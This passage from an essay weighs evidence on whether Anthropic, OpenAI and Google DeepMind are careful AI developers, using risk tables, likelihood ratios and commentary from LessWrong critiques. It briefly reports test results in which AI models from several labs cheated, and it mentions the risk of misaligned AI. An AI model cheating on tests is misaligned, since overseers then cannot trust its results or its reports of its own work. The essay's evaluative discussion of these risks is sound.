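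Even the comparison with rivals isn't settled. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique on LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic's models are "obviously less prosaically misaligned than OpenAI's", meaning that they misbehave less in everyday ways. Days later, Gray Swan's tests found that OpenAI's best model cheated less often than Anthropic's. Cheating is only one kind of misbehaviour, but the result shows that the difference isn't obvious.

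Whether Anthropic is good enough depends on how dangerous AI is, and the evidence about its conduct can't settle that. Suppose three people agree that the world is safer if Anthropic builds the most advanced AI first, but disagree about the risk of a catastrophe:

| View of the risk | Risk if a rival leads | Risk if Anthropic leads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failures are unlikely | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
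| The problems are hard, but careful companies can solve most of them | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| The problems are beyond any company's current methods | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

The first person may be satisfied with Anthropic, although even a 1% risk is a lot if the catastrophe could kill billions of people. The second has the strongest reason to want Anthropic in the lead but will still find a 10% risk intolerable, and could support the company while demanding a law to slow it down without contradiction. The third will think that Anthropic's superiority hardly matters and that only stopping everyone would help much.

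Anthropic's presence may also speed up the race, which would raise the risk whoever wins. If Anthropic has an even chance of leading, its participation lowers the overall risk only if this added risk is less than half the difference in the table. That limit is 15 points in the second view, 2.5 in the third and 0.5 in the first. The strategy therefore looks best to people who think AI is very dangerous and that careful engineering can remove most of the danger.

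Mowshowitz similarly thinks, without giving numbers, that Anthropic looks great if its approaches can solve the problems, and that if they can't, things look grim "for everyone". CA23 describes Anthropic's strategy as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then using its lead to pause for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which would leave very little time for the most important work. But it allows that the strategy might be optimal if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible.

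Amodei believes the risk of an AI disaster depends heavily on how people build and govern AI, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. That is surely true to some extent, and it is why a careful company can be worth having. But it doesn't establish how far care can reduce the risk, and the second and third people in the table disagree about that. Anthropic also doesn't control how others build AI. Constantin notes that in October, four months after Mythos went on general sale, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

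So8res (2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, also posted on LessWrong, that being the safest competitor is not enough. The post takes no confident position on whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you think you can do it more safely than others. But it argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. This duty is a useful test because people can apply it without agreeing on the exact risk. Amodei's proposals for speed limits and outside evaluators count in Anthropic's favour, and the leaked draft bill counts against it.

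### The same method applied to OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's July incident resembles the fourth row of the first table, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and most companies would then have confessed. Using that row's invented inputs, the disclosure favours "careless" over "careful" by a factor of 2.7. Counting the company's published safety research reduces the factor to 1.8, which leaves a 36% chance that the company is careful. The missed warnings before the attack should lower that chance further.

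Some of OpenAI's actions are better evidence that it is careful than research papers are. It slowed work on Astra in response to its own tests, abandoned a training run in September and let in outside investigators, though with tight limits on what they could examine. Suppose half of careful companies and a tenth of careless ones would interrupt important work because of their own findings. That alone would favour "careful" by a factor of 5, more than offsetting the July disclosure. The factor should be smaller for OpenAI, because by August it was under intense pressure to act. Its models' low rate of cheating is also favourable evidence, but mainly about its training rather than its security.

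Google DeepMind is harder to assess because it has announced no comparable incident. If outsiders find half of all hidden incidents, its clean record favours "careful" by the factor of 1.3 calculated earlier, and its research raises this to 1.9, a probability of about 65%. This doesn't show that Google is more careful than OpenAI, because the clean record is no evidence of care if outsiders find only a tenth of hidden incidents.

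Google's safety documents can also go out of date quickly. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, and Mowshowitz wrote that this largely invalidated his review of Argon's model and safety cards, though the cards still gave him a basis for looking at Carbon. With so little evidence, observers should not change their view of Google DeepMind much.
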